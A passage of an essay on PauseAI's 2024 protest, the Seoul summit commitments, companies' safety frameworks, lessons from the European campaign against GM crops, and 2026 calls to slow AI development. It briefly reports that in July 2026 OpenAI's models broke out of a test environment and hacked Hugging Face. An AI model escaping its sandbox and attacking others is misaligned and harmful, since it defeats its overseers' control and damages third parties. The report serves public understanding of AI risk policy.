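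The leaders also said they intended to link their countries' AI safety institutes in a network for sharing testing methods and information about models. The think tank CSIS considered this a substantive result, since Japan, South Korea and Canada had now announced institutes of their own. The US government scheduled the network's first meeting for that November in San Francisco. The institutes could help find dangerous capabilities, but the leaders gave them no power to stop a company from training a model.

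### The companies' promises

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the summit's opening day. One of their promises was close to a pause. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed this as a commitment to halt dangerous models until companies could make them safe, but said regulation would have to accompany it.

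The Seoul commitments differed from PauseAI's demand mainly in that companies would judge themselves. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the full text, shows that each company would set its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and assess whether its models had crossed them. Each would publish a safety framework before the French summit. The commitments were voluntary, and companies could change their approach if they publicly explained why.

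PauseAI, unimpressed, listed only two results from Seoul: the companies' promise to publish safety policies and the statement by 27 countries. It said of the companies that "previous voluntary commitments were ignored", which was harsh but not baseless. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites an April Politico report that three of the four developers that had agreed at Bletchley to testing before release had not yet given Britain's safety institute access. The delay does not show that they refused, though. Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, had accused OpenAI of refusing to let the British government test its next model, but on 17 May he withdrew the claim as probably false.

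In December 2025, ten months after the French summit, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published policies. Only ten of the sixteen companies that had signed in Seoul were on the list. The six missing signatories were IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute.

Anthropic openly weakened its promise. Its original 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of those recommendations, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still delay development in some circumstances, such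 as when it had a clear lead over its rivals, and would strongly consider a pause in others. Anthropic reasons, much as PauseAI does, that if one developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace. That is a good reason to want a treaty, but it is hard to reconcile with the promise in Seoul, which did not depend on what rivals did.

Thresholds also proved hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) explained that because its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. The companies in Seoul had assumed they could tell when a model crossed a threshold.

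OpenAI did stop some of its work. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety, and that its framework had committed it to do so at the Critical level.

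So a written threshold can lead to a real halt. But OpenAI decided for itself what to stop and when to resume, and its framework lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (as quoted in Fortune, 2025).

### The case for starting small

One objection to the protest is that if a summit of 27 governments could not produce a pause, a dozen people outside an office had no chance of doing so. Miller had answered this objection two weeks before the protest, in an online post that ended by advertising it.

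He expected public concern about AI to rise suddenly, as people realised AI was about to take their jobs. Researchers who worried about AI had been unprepared for the attention that followed ChatGPT, and he did not want the movement to miss the next opportunity. He expected the small group PauseAI was building to be the foundation for a much larger one. He argued that judging AI protests by their present size would be like judging the impact of AI by the models of 2024.

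Miller also thought AI was an easier cause than climate change, because protesters were asking people to give up something that did not exist yet. As an example of what an organised group could do, he quoted a politician whose phone rang for five weeks after a joke mocking the sugar industry. The example is weaker than it looks, because the callers thought their jobs were at stake, and in 2024 few people could say the same about a pause.

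His position was milder than PauseAI's. He put the chance that GPT-5, OpenAI's next major model, would cause human extinction at roughly 1 in 10,000. He would have accepted its release if a pause followed, but he wanted to prevent GPT-6. He thought there was still a little time, which fits his view of the protests as preparation.

Some who replied doubted that such a movement was worth building. The critic who went into most detail argued that activism works best against simple and widespread oppression, and has a poor record on complex technical questions. Environmentalists, the critic said, had been right about the climate but had harmed their own cause by opposing nuclear power and genetically modified crops. The critic preferred the quieter influence that experts at RAND, an American research organisation, had on nuclear strategy.

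The same critic worried that founders could lose control of a movement. People join because they like its methods, and then they help choose its next ones. Founders who begin with careful arguments may therefore end up with followers, and eventually leaders, who have no patience for such arguments. The movement will continue even if early supporters who regret this leave.

Miller called this probably the best argument against PauseAI. He replied that the world's existing path was riskier, and listed successful campaigns, including those of the abolitionists, the suffragettes and the civil rights movement. But most of his examples were fights against oppression, where the critic had already agreed that protest works. He was more convincing when he pointed out that careful argument fails too. Experts had warned about pandemics long before Covid, and governments had done little.

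He also expected PauseAI to be hard to divert from its purpose, because its name stated its policy and people could see the danger of creating something smarter than themselves without understanding the technical details. But a crowd can demand a pause without having any view on how much computing power should require a licence, so experts would still have to settle many of the details that determine whether a pause works.

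### The campaign against modified crops

A 2023 research project also examined the critic's example of modified crops, to assess whether protests could bring about an American pause on AI. Its author spent 70 to 80 hours on the history of the European campaign, surveyed six expert historians and disclosed having taken part in several AI protests.

The European campaign succeeded quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to genetically modified crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. National governments banned crops that the EU had approved, supermarkets stopped selling them, and from 1999 to 2002 the EU in effect halted new approvals. The author found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups attracted a lot of attention with stunts, such as dressing as superheroes to take over the headquarters of Monsanto, a seed company.

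The campaigners were also lucky. Mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep had no logical connection with genetically modified food, but they led to increasingly sceptical coverage that the campaign could use. Miller was hoping for roughly the same thing, that an event nobody could schedule would happen when a group was ready for it.

But the comparison with AI is limited. Campaigners against modified crops had allies in government, including Green parties, and the author thought AI protesters' lack of such allies outweighed all the reasons for optimism. Individual European countries could ban the crops without waiting for a treaty. Shoppers gained little from modified food, so supermarkets lost little by dropping it, whereas many people find AI useful and often get it free. The author therefore thought the case was relevant to a temporary American pause, far less than the global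 treaty PauseAI wanted.

A commenter pointed out that most plant experts consider Europe's restrictions on the crops a mistake, and the author agreed that Europe had over-regulated them. The case therefore supports Miller's claim that small protests can help to stop a technology, but also his critic's fear that they may stop the wrong one.

### Turnout by 2026

London is the best test of Miller's prediction of growth. About 20 people protested there in May 2024, and a few dozen in the summer of 2025. In late February 2026, about 300 marched past the offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI ran the march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. Pull the Plug put the total for the day at 500. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI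 is building it*, PauseAI called the march the largest AI safety protest to date.

San Francisco also had bigger protests later. About 200 people marched there in March 2026, compared with about a dozen in May 2024, and there was another march in July. The larger turnout does not show that the 2024 protesters helped bring it about.

Miller was right that the protests would grow, but neither city has had the surge he was preparing for. A march of three hundred people is small by London's standards. He told Transformer that it would be "tiny compared to what comes next", repeating his earlier prediction with a later date. Waiting for a surge also costs money, and PauseAI warned in 2026 that it had only enough to last until October.

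Much of the growth in London probably came from new allies with other concerns. Marchers often mentioned the water that data centres use. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators objected to companies copying their work, and one invited speaker hardly mentioned AI. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down. That is much vaguer than a pause until developers can prove their models safe. PauseAI's own leaders still spoke about extinction, but they were sharing the platform with people who wanted different things.

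### Staying within the law

PauseAI tries to keep its movement focused on its aims, partly by requiring protesters to obey the law. The group sees its protests as a way to show politicians how many voters care, and it refuses to ally with anyone it expects to foster violence. Illegal protest could also alienate sympathetic employees of AI companies, the intended readers of the sign outside OpenAI calling for resignations.

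Elmore enforced the rule by expelling two PauseAI supporters, who went on to found Stop AI. That she could do this is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that founders will lose control of their movement, but PauseAI's rules did not apply to the new group.

It is hard to know whether such a strict rule makes PauseAI more effective. Campaigners against genetically modified crops blocked ships and destroyed crops, and the number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The study suggested that this wider range of tactics had helped them. It still advised AI protesters against sabotaging the chip supply, which would put off potential supporters and invite a government crackdown. Peaceful disruption, such as interrupting a major AI conference, seemed more promising, though the evidence on whether it wins public support was mixed.

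### Calls for a slowdown in 2026

By 2026, some of the people PauseAI had protested against also wanted to slow down. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). This open letter asked the US government to back an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The next month, according to Forlini, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters it was important to start building tools to coordinate "this sort of pacing across labs and across countries".

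In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

None of this is the open-ended halt to training that PauseAI wanted. Amodei opposes a general pause, and under his plan training would apparently continue unless the government objected. The letter's signatories wanted the means to slow down, which governments might not use. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes "pacing" as industry shorthand for targeted slowdowns rather than a full stop.

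Even so, the two sides had grown closer. A government that can block a training run has some of the power PauseAI wanted for its international agency, and Altman's support for a slowdown came nearer to what PauseAI had asked of companies in 2024 than anything OpenAI offered then.

No evidence links these calls to the protest of May 2024. OpenAI attributed its own slowdown to the Hugging Face attack, Astra's hacking ability and rapid progress in its research, and the employees published their letter within weeks of the attack. The calls were much more likely a response to what AI systems had begun to do than to a small demonstration two years earlier.
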